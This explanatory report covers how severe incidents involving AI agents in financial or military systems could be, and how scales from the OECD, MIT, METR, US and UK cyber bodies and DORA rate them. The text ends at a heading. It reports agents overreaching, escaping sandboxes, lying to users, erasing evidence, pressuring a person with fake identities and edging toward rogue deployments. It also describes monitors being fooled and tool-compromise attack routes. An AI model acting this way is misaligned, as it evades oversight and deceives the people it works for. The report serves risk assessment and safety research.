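# AI agents with access to financial or military systems: how severe an incident could be, and how severity is rated

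## What is being assessed, and what counts as catastrophic

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot returns a single answer. Its tools may include a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. During 2026, several agents entered the computer systems of real organisations without a person directing each step. In the best-known case, the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage so far has been small, but banks, payment networks and armed forces also depend on computer systems, and some of them now use agents. The potential severity of an incident in these systems depends first on what an agent can reach.

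### Permissions, credentials and reach

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines three terms. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one customer's file or sending money from one account. A credential is a password, key or digital token that lets its holder use permissions. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause the surrounding system to do at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool within its reach. Effective authority matters most for assessing potential damage, and it is often far broader than the agent's task requires.

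Their running example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. To summarise one project's open issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If its user signs in with an older, broader type of token, it gets about 40 tools that work on every project the user can open, and 16 of them can make changes. Attackers can exploit this extra access. In one reported case, a malicious instruction in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private projects.

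Even careful developers can give an agent too much access. An agent is useful because it can take on tasks that its developer did not foresee, which tempts developers to grant broad sets of tools and credentials at the start, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Asking the user to approve each extension of access helps less than one would hope, because users may approve almost every request. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Developers can also set narrower limits, such as on the recipient and amount of a payment. An agent that may pay any sum to anyone has a far more severe worst case than one that may pay up to $500 to listed suppliers, even though both have the same tool.

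An agent's permissions set the minimum it can reach, and how much further it gets depends on its skill at breaking in and on the defences around it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the strong claim that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent becomes. This is true of the credential but less clearly true of the resource behind it, because an agent may find another credential or a software flaw that makes credentials unnecessary. Parkinson and colleagues exclude credentials and channels missing from the declared deployment from their threat model, meaning their stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what result. The break-ins of 2026 fall into the category they exclude.

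### Three routes to the same damage

Suppose an AI agent sends money out of a bank when the money should have stayed there. This could have happened in at least three ways.

An incident is misuse if a person directed the agent to take the harmful action, whether or not that person owns the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an invented case. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record.

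Or the agent may have taken a harmful step that no operator or attacker asked for (undirected action). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying an ABC News report, described a minor case involving an AI assistant whose user wanted a place in a gym class. Without the user's approval, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It then could not undo the removal.

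The last route is error by an agent that was authorized to use the system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. Error can be hard to distinguish from undirected action. The rough test is whether the agent did its assigned task badly or took on something outside that task.

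Writers often use "misuse" for all of these. The permission-scoping paper applies the word to an agent's improper use of a credential it holds, whatever the agent's reasoning. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "intentional or unintentional misuse". This loose usage obscures the fact that the cases need different safeguards. Screening users does nothing about an agent that acts undirected, and better training of the agent may do little about a determined criminal. An agent that does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to cause harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though its argument concerns future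 and far more general systems.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes as a much less likely source of severe harm than misuse or misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. This seems right for AI in general, but it may not hold for banks and armies, where an authorised agent that makes a mistake has no defences to get past.

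Some dangers fit none of the routes. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* notes that AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence, where the harm could come from how states react to each other's systems, with no single agent at fault. Loss of control also differs from the routes because it is a possible outcome of any of them. It means that the people responsible cannot reliably stop, limit or correct what an AI system does.

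### The layers of financial and military systems

"Access to the financial system" can mean access to any of several systems. Each bank keeps a ledger of what it owes its customers and what they owe it, and the money in an ordinary account is an entry in that ledger. Payment systems carry instructions from one bank to another. In settlement, banks pay what they owe each other, commonly by moving balances they hold at the central bank. Exchanges match buyers and sellers of shares and other securities, and clearing houses stand between the two sides so that a trade still goes through if one of them fails. Much of this depends on shared suppliers, above all a few cloud companies that rent computing power to many financial firms.

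The outer layer of military systems consists of ordinary office systems, such as email, personnel files and purchasing, and the networks of the contractors who build and maintain equipment. The next layer contains logistics systems, which track fuel, parts and transport, and command-support systems, which assemble information for officers. The innermost layer contains weapon controls and, in nuclear-armed states, nuclear command, which is the set of arrangements through which a leader authorises the use of nuclear weapons and the forces carry out the order.

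Access to one layer does not give access to the next, because the layers have different owners and different credentials. A bank employee's login does not work at the central bank, and a settlement system checks a bank's instructions against its balance and limits before carrying them out. Engineers also divide networks into segments and restrict the traffic between them. Reading a defence contractor's email leaves an agent far from controlling a missile, because armed forces generally keep classified networks on separate equipment, apart from the public internet, and nuclear launch procedures generally require more than one person to act.

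Separating systems may not contain the harm, for two reasons. First, the separation can be badly done. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented cases, an attacker gets in through a scheduling component of a customer-support agent and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation never properly divided the environment. Second, harm can spread beyond the systems the agent can access. If a cloud supplier stops working, the banks that depend on it may stop too, even though nobody has touched their ledgers. False data in a logistics system could mislead a commander without giving anyone control of a weapon. An assessment therefore has to cover both the systems the agent could enter and whatever depends on them.

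### Severity, likelihood, and harm that did not happen

Suppose a small bank lets an agent pay suppliers' invoices overnight. One night the agent pays forty $500 invoices twice, and in the morning staff recover $18,000 of the extra $20,000. The realised harm, meaning the damage the event did, is $2,000. The potential harm is $3 million, because the agent's credential allowed 300 payments a night of up to $10,000 each, and the same fault could have sent out that much before anyone looked. If a clerk had stopped the duplicate payments before they left, the event would have been a near miss, with no realised harm but the same potential harm.

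Severity is how bad an outcome is, and likelihood is how probable it is. Suppose the $2,000 loss happens on one night in 100 and the $3 million loss on one night in 100,000. The average cost per night is then $20 for the small loss ($2,000 ÷ 100) and $30 for the large one ($3,000,000 ÷ 100,000). The large loss adds more to the average even though it will probably never happen to the bank, while the small one happens several times a year.

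The $3 million figure assumes the same bank and the same credential on a worse night, but other assumptions are possible. Someone could imagine the fault at a bank a thousand times larger, or an agent that also breaks into the payment network. Each added assumption would make the potential harm larger but less likely. Much of the disagreement over the incidents of 2026 is about how many such assumptions are reasonable.

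OECD writers do not always keep severity and probability apart. Perset and Aranda note that potential harm is often expressed as the risk or likelihood of damage, and they define risk as a function of both probability and severity. Combining the two works for a chemical plant with decades of accident records. With AI agents in banks or armies, one can sometimes estimate the size of a loss but have almost no basis for estimating its probability, and a single risk figure would hide that difference. Severity also depends on more than the size of the loss. The OECD's explanatory page *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, and a bank can often recover a mistaken payment, while deaths are irreversible.

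### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Perset and Aranda then grade incidents and hazards by severity.

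| Grade | Harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | Any of the listed harms |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
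| AI disaster | Actual | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

"Disaster" is this scheme's closest term to what people usually mean by a catastrophe. Some other scales set levels by deaths or sums of money, but "disaster" has no numerical threshold and depends on whether the harm exceeds the capacity to cope. A billion-dollar theft from a large international bank might not qualify if the bank's reserves absorbed the loss. Several days without working payments in a small country might qualify, even if they cost much less.

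The grades do not always fit financial and military cases well. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a week-long stoppage of card payments that left every record intact would have to qualify under another heading, such as serious harm to communities. A bigger problem for assessing worst cases is that the highest grade for potential harm is "serious hazard", so a near miss that might have killed one person receives the same grade as one that might have started a war.

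*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) makes the five grades a mandatory field on a proposed reporting form. The field accepts more than one answer, so a reporter could apparently mark a single event as both an incident, for the harm it caused, and a serious hazard, for the harm it might have caused. The form also lists financial services and national defence among the critical functions an event can affect. It has no field for which layer of those functions the AI system reached, and figures for economic loss or deaths are optional.

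### Where the evidence comes from

Incident reports are the only direct evidence of what agents have done outside a laboratory, and they are incomplete. The OECD's monitor draws on news stories, which language models sort into incidents and hazards. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD says that it does not independently verify these and that they are probably only a subset of what happens. If a bank quietly corrects an agent's error, there is no news story for the monitor to pick up. Near misses are even less likely to be recorded, which is one reason *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks to safety-critical industries for ways of collecting them. Ezell and colleagues add that public databases usually lack the agent's activity logs and written reasoning. Without those, an outsider may be unable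 to tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction planted by an attacker.

Controlled tests fill part of this gap. Researchers place an agent in a mock network, where they can record every step, repeat the attempt and change the defences. This measures what the agent can do under known conditions, but the results apply to a real bank only to the extent that the mock network resembles one. Economists model the losses from a disruption, such as a payment system failing for a day, and usually assume that somebody could cause it. A claim that an agent could cause a loss of a certain size therefore needs both a test and a model, plus an argument that the agent in the test could cause the disruption in the model.

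There is no comparable calculation for war. In crisis simulations, people or AI systems play the decision-makers, and researchers record their choices. These simulations can reveal unforeseen ways for a false alarm to lead to an attack, but a path that occurs in one game out of ten can't be assumed to have a one-in-ten chance of occurring in reality. Probability estimates therefore rely on expert judgement. Surveys can show how much experts agree and how wide their ranges are, but for events that have never happened, there is no record to show whose estimates are accurate.

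## Scales that rate the harm done

The OECD's grades contain no figures, so two analysts could reasonably place the same bank loss in different grades. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a scale with figures, which grew out of work at Georgetown University. A public tracker of AI incidents and a large expert survey now use it too. Governments, financial regulators and the insurance industry have separate scales for cyber incidents, which apply whether or not AI was involved.

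### Five levels of harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* takes its types of harm from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Data on tangible harm are more consistent because it is easier to detect. The *Harm Taxonomy* keeps this approach and adds levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each of its ten types of harm has its own criteria, which are numerical where the type allows. MIT FutureTech, an MIT research group, defines the three types most relevant to banks and armed forces as follows.

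| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | None, or brief local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | Widespread regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million |
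| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Property damage has the same dollar bands. Most of the other types, such as damage to democratic norms, rely on verbal descriptions.

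Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the scale in a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. Level 5, catastrophic loss, originally began at $10 billion. A pilot with six experts showed that this was too low, because estimates of the current annual damage from some risks already exceeded it. The team raised the bottom of level 5 to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion.

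At least one real event falls into the gap. A former White House official estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 malware outbreak, caused more than $10 billion in damage. A later version of the scale, in Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, avoids the problem by extending level 4 to $100 billion and rounding ambiguous cases down. That is the sensible way to read the scale, but it makes level 4 very wide, covering losses from $100 million to $100 billion.

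The bands also imply an exchange rate between lives and money, which changes at level 5. US regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. By that measure, the minimum death toll is worth 13 times the minimum financial loss at both level 3 (one death or $1 million) and level 4 (100 deaths or $100 million). At level 5, the minimum of a million deaths is worth $13 trillion, which is 130 times the $100 billion financial threshold. With the original $10 billion threshold, the ratio would have been 1,300, so the revision that opened the gap also made the top level more consistent with the others. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the rating tool behind the tracker, does not claim that different types of harm at the same level are equivalent.

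The ten types do not include national security. An agent that copied a country's war plans would not injure anyone or damage anything, so the incident might score 1 on most of the scale. The MIT tracker records national-security impact separately, so anyone who sorts incidents by harm level alone could overlook the most important military cases.

### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker assigns levels

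The Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. Each incident in the export has 30 ratings, three for each of ten types of harm. The three ratings cover direct harm from the incident itself, indirect harm that followed from it, and inferred harm that the report suggests but may not state.

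A language model assigns the severity ratings. In the original design, which Mylius describes, the model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and sorts the incident by type of risk. A second request then gives the model only the structured list of harms and asks it to rate the severity of each one. The reports are left out because Mylius found that commentary in them contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

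Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, and a few were much further off. One level is a large error on this scale, since it can mean rating a $1 million loss as a $100 million one. Verbal criteria caused more errors than numerical ones.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful but very small test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated ten types of harm in each, following the same instructions as the model. The test measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa between the two reviewers was only 0.31, conventionally described as "fair" agreement. It may be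 low partly because most incidents cause few of the ten harms. When nearly every rating is 1, chance agreement is high, so a few differences are enough to lower kappa considerably.

The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on joint ratings, which several language models matched at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the classifier's agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts. This is fair, but the reviewers agreed so loosely that matching their level of agreement is not a demanding standard. The results also suggest that ten incidents are too few to distinguish accuracy from luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was among the three that most clearly exceeded the human baseline for harm severity, but it was the least consistent of the eight models when rating the same incident repeatedly.

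The top of the scale also calls for caution. Giudici and colleagues count ten incidents at level 5 for direct financial loss and 1,166 at level 1, a level that also covers incidents with no such loss. If the level 5 ratings are right, AI has directly caused ten losses of at least $100 billion each, or at least $10 billion each if the classifier used the older threshold. Both are hard to believe. Some of the ten may be falls in a company's market value, such as the roughly $100 billion that Alphabet lost in a day in February 2023 after its chatbot made an error in an advertisement. Others may be totals that a news story gave for a whole category of fraud. Those ten records need checking before anyone cites the Tracker as evidence that AI has already caused financial catastrophes.

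Like the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database relies on news stories. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) points out that it therefore over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that it is also biased towards events reported in English. The paper separates three factors that are combined in a raw count: how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI systems, and how often each use causes harm. If banks doubled the number of agents they run and each agent stayed exactly as safe, reported incidents would probably still rise.

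A single entry can also represent many harmful events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found 12 entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised reports about large numbers of users.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where voluntary reports can be checked against compulsory ones, because California requires companies to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to infer from the AI Incident Database alone which phase of risk the technology was in. Their results agreed with the compulsory data barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.062. Banking has no comparable public record of AI failures, so the same check is impossible there. The Tracker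 is useful for finding cases and comparing their severity, but the share of its incidents at level 4 or 5 is poor evidence of how often agents cause severe harm.

### Scales for cyber incidents of any cause

The White House published the US Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016 so that agencies could agree on how strongly to respond to an incident. Level 0 is for events of no consequence. Levels 1 to 4 depend on the expected effect on public health and safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties. A level 1 incident is unlikely to affect these, a level 2 incident may affect them, a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant impact. Level 5 is an emergency that poses an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

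Agencies seldom announce the level they have chosen, but the phrase "significant cyber incident" means level 3 or above. Three US agencies used it in December 2020 for the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders entered government departments through a tampered software update. The schema's use of "may" and "likely" lets officials assign a high level before much damage has occurred. The schema also considers what the attacker seems to intend, from defacing a website to causing physical damage. Intent would be hard to assess if an AI agent took a harmful step nobody had asked for.

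The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps victims of serious attacks, numbers its six categories in the opposite direction. Category 6 covers an attack on an individual. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, is an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths. In between, the category depends largely on the victim. A serious impact on a medium-sized organisation is category 4, one on a large organisation is category 3, and one on central government, essential services or the wider economy is category 2. The NCSC rated WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, as category 2 on the version of the scale it used then.

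The NCSC's criteria also count the risk of harm, not only harm done. An attack that poses a considerable risk to central government is category 3, and so is one that has seriously harmed a large company, so a reader who sees only the category can't tell which happened.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body set up with support from the UK insurance industry, rates only cyber events. Its scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most severe, and is based on the estimated financial loss in the UK and the share of UK organisations affected. It generally considers only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations. A cyberattack at the end of August 2025 halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Centre estimated the loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers, and placed the event in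 category 3. On the MIT scale the same sum, about $2.5 billion, would be level 4. The ratings differ because the scales do, so a rating such as "3 out of 5" means little without the name of its scale.

Financial firms in the European Union follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It has no ladder of levels. An incident is either major, in which case the firm must report it to its supervisor, or it isn't. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, summarise the main thresholds:

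- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- a financial impact above €100,000

The detailed rules add other thresholds, including more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function. Broadly, an incident that affects critical services is major if it passes two thresholds, but malicious, unauthorised access to the systems behind those services can be enough by itself. An AI agent that broke into a bank's systems and took nothing might therefore cause a major incident, although it is debatable whether the access would count as "malicious" if nobody told the agent to break in.

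DORA's thresholds are low because they determine when a supervisor should hear about a problem, and a false alarm does far less harm than a late warning. Supervisors publish only anonymised totals, so there is no public list of rated incidents to compare with WannaCry or the Jaguar Land Rover incident.

### One outage on three scales

A hypothetical payment company, licensed in Ireland, handles card payments for 160,000 shops in Ireland and the UK. One Saturday, an AI agent that maintains its software installs a faulty update. For six hours, 40,000 of the shops cannot accept cards, and about 1.2 million shoppers have a payment refused. The company spends $800,000 on repairs and compensation. The shops lose $30 million in sales, two-thirds of it in the UK. Nobody is hurt, and no data are lost.

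| Scale | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT harm scale | Level 3, substantial | Indirect financial loss of $30 million |
| DORA | Major incident | A critical service fails and the outage passes three thresholds |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | No category | UK losses are far below £100 million |

The MIT rating depends on whose losses the rater includes. The company's own $800,000 loss is level 2, and the shops' missed sales are level 3. For infrastructure, two raters who agree on every fact could reasonably assign different levels. A rater who considers the outage a local disruption would choose level 2, while one who regards card payments in two countries as a critical service would choose level 3.

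DORA's financial threshold covers only costs that the firm itself bears, so the shops' losses don't count. The $800,000 is well above the €100,000 threshold. The outage also affects 25% of the company's clients and lasts longer than two hours, so it passes three thresholds, and only two are required. It fails the 24-hour test, and it fails the test of two member states because the UK is no longer one. If the supervisor regards the shops as the company's clients, the 1.2 million shoppers have little effect on the result.

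The Cyber Monitoring Centre would count the shops' losses but leave the event unrated, because it looks for events large enough to matter to the national economy. A regulator that needs an early warning and an insurer worried about thousands of simultaneous claims have good reasons to set different thresholds. Both "a major incident under EU law" and "too small to categorise" are true of this outage, so a rating quoted without its scale can mislead readers.

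### Averages, hidden harms and indirect losses

Severity levels rank harms but don't show how much worse each level is than the one below it. Averaging them treats every step as equal, which can be badly misleading. If two incidents cost $50 million each, both are level 3 and the average is 3. If one incident costs $5,000 and another $200 billion, they are levels 1 and 5, which also average 3, though the total loss is 2,000 times larger. Saeri and colleagues publish average severities for the risks in their survey. Three risks tie at 3.49 out of 5, even though the estimated chance of a level 5 outcome differs among them by almost five percentage points. They also publish the experts' probabilities for each level, which are much more informative than the averages.

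Giudici and colleagues set out to score severity without assuming equal steps between levels, but one of their scores appears to rank types of harm exactly as a simple average would. The score is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level. If straight lines join the points, that area equals the average level plus 0.5, all divided by 6. The published values fit this formula. It gives 0.25 if every incident is at level 1, and direct environmental harm, which is rare in the database, scores 0.2499.

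Their other main measures show how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Environmental and infrastructure harms score highest, but only because almost all incidents are rated level 1 for those types. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not indicate greater severity, but suggest it could help people choose which harms to examine first. A count of incidents at level 4 and above would be easier to defend for that purpose, since it uses only the order of the levels.

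MIT FutureTech told the experts in the Delphi study to rate an incident with several types of harm at the highest applicable level. The rule is simple and prevents many trivial ratings from diluting a severe one, but it discards information. A cyberattack that caused a $20 million loss would be level 3 whether or not it also killed five people and cut off a region's electricity. The rule also requires levels to be comparable across types of harm, because it ranks a level 4 financial loss above a level 3 loss of life. On the published bands, a $150 million theft with no casualties would rank above an attack that killed 90 people, an ordering few people would agree with.

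Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, with level 4 as one of its triggers, and tried it on ten cases. Two cases, one about sexual deepfakes and the other about psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 3 for several types of harm but did not reach level 4 for any. The scale had no method for combining these ratings. Both cases still triggered a response because the procedure let assessors group related events and judge them together.

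Grouping related incidents would affect ratings in finance too. Suppose an agent took $900,000 from each of 200 banks by exploiting the same flaw. Each theft would be level 2, but the total of $180 million would be level 4. DORA requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause, but only within a single firm. The 200 banks could therefore each report a modest loss, or no major incident, until a supervisor noticed the connection.

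Indirect losses are difficult to count even when everyone agrees to include them. In the payment example, $30 million is the value of the sales missed during the six hours. If half of the shoppers came back the next day, the shops lost $15 million in sales. If the shops would have kept 20% of that as profit, they were $3 million worse off. The bands are wide enough that all three figures fall within level 3, so the rating is the same whichever is used. For an outage ten times larger, the figures would be $300 million, $150 million and $30 million, and the rating would be level 3 or level 4 depending on which was used.

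The order of harms in the Tracker's own data shifts in the same way. Among the ten types of harm, Giudici and colleagues rank financial harm fourth by direct severity and first by inferred severity. Much of the apparent financial damage from AI therefore depends on a language model inferring losses that the original reports may not have established.

Even a perfect count of losses would leave out the harm that could have happened. One of the ten cases in the study by Gomez and colleagues was a platform for AI agents that exposed its database. The realised harm was level 2 or 3, but the potential harm, had someone exploited the flaw, was level 4 or 5. The ratings of the payment company's outage omit potential harm too. If the agent's credentials had also allowed it to alter the balances of all 160,000 shops, the MIT rating would still be level 3, the incident would still be major under DORA,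 and the Cyber Monitoring Centre would still give it no category.

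## Scales that rate how far an agent exceeded its limits

Suppose a bank asks an AI agent to check one branch's accounts. The agent finds an employee's password in a shared folder, uses it to open the bank's central ledger, and then falsely tells its user that it worked only from the branch's records. The event is level 1, negligible, on the MIT harm scale because no balance has changed and nobody has lost money, but the bank would still have good reason to switch the agent off.

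The agent that paid forty invoices twice did more damage, costing its bank $2,000, but it used only the credential and tool the bank had given it. The ledger agent is more worrying because it found a way past a restriction and then lied about it.

The main argument for rating an agent's conduct is that damage depends partly on luck, such as what a password happened to open and who was watching at the time. Conduct is better evidence of what the agent would do with a different password. Harmless breaches are also common enough to study, so researchers don't have to wait for many disasters. But conduct alone indicates little about the stakes. An agent that cheats on a programming test may behave as badly as one that enters a payment network, although the second could do more damage.

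Other researchers rate the state of control, meaning how far people can still stop or correct an AI system.

### Overreach and deception

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, rates agents' conduct. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers cases in which agents deliberately took steps that were clearly against their user's intention. It therefore leaves out most misuse, such as an agent robbing a bank on its user's orders, and most honest mistakes, such as an agent bungling an authorised payment.

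Each incident receives separate scores for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), getting around safeguards and using resources the agent was not meant to have. The report's examples of deception include lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a false claim, erasing evidence and choosing a method because it is less likely to attract attention.

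It makes sense to rate exceeding limits and deceiving people on separate axes because an agent can do either one alone, though the ledger agent did both. For example, an agent might break out of a sandbox and report this openly, or stay inside and invent its test results.

Each axis has four tiers, based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, then places each incident at a point within its tier. Placement for overreach depends on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing, and placement for deception depends on how hard the act would have been to discover reliably.

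The tiers are based on the oversight an act would have required, so the rating does not depend on how careful the victim was. The ledger agent would be in the same tier if it had done the same thing at a bank with no monitoring. The tiers also help people design safeguards, because a bank can compare them with the checks it runs.

The scoring within tiers suits banks and armed forces less well, because it gives more weight to how difficult the breach was and ignores the importance of what the agent reached. Suppose one agent breaks out of a well-built sandbox to read the answers to a test, while another enters a payment system through an unprotected account. If both are in the same tier, the first agent could get the higher overreach score.

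The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply, because a grader has to work out what the agent understood at the time. METR acknowledges that many public reports contain very little information, which makes grading harder. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded some of its own misconduct, because seven of the incidents come from its system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). Nothing suggests that this distorted the scores, and any distortion would affect only positions within a tier, but a second grader from another company would be an easy check.

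### What the 44 incidents contain

METR's catalogue has 44 incidents, of which 18 come from its own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use. It left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

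In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

METR's conclusion is strongest where a company records an agent's reasoning and checks it. One of METR's researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Today's models do similar brainstorming in writing when they work on hard tasks, so a monitor can read it. A bank that sees only the agent's finished transactions has less protection.

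METR also compared the worst incidents with what agents would need for a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Some incidents came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. The agents appeared to be far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

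METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. So on the evidence up to mid-2026, the ledger agent is a more realistic worry for a bank than an agent that sets out to seize the bank.

The catalogue's total of 44 does not measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Almost half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

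The count also predates July 2026. METR collected the cases for an assessment in February and March. METR says it updates the catalogue, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* still cited 44 cases. The figures therefore describe the agents of early 2026 and omit the Hugging Face attack, which METR's president discussed separately before a Senate subcommittee in September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

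At least one later case involves more elaborate deception than the ledger agent's lie. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model created fake identities to pressure a person into approving its attempts to install malicious software. Anthropic found it very difficult to steer the model away from this, even after telling it that real developers were involved. The model clearly exceeded its limits, but its deception is harder to place on METR's axis, which concerns hiding from detection, because the model lied to an outsider whose approval it needed.

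A much larger tally comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, including over 300 in July, almost twice the June figure. The Observatory counts any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming (broadly, pursuing hidden aims) or related behaviour. One of its cases is the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The Observatory relies on people posting about incidents on X, and most of the posts come from software developers. It thinks its total is too low, which is probably right. However, the July increase may be partly due to publicity around the Hugging Face attack, which would have made people more willing to post.

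### Degrees of loss of control

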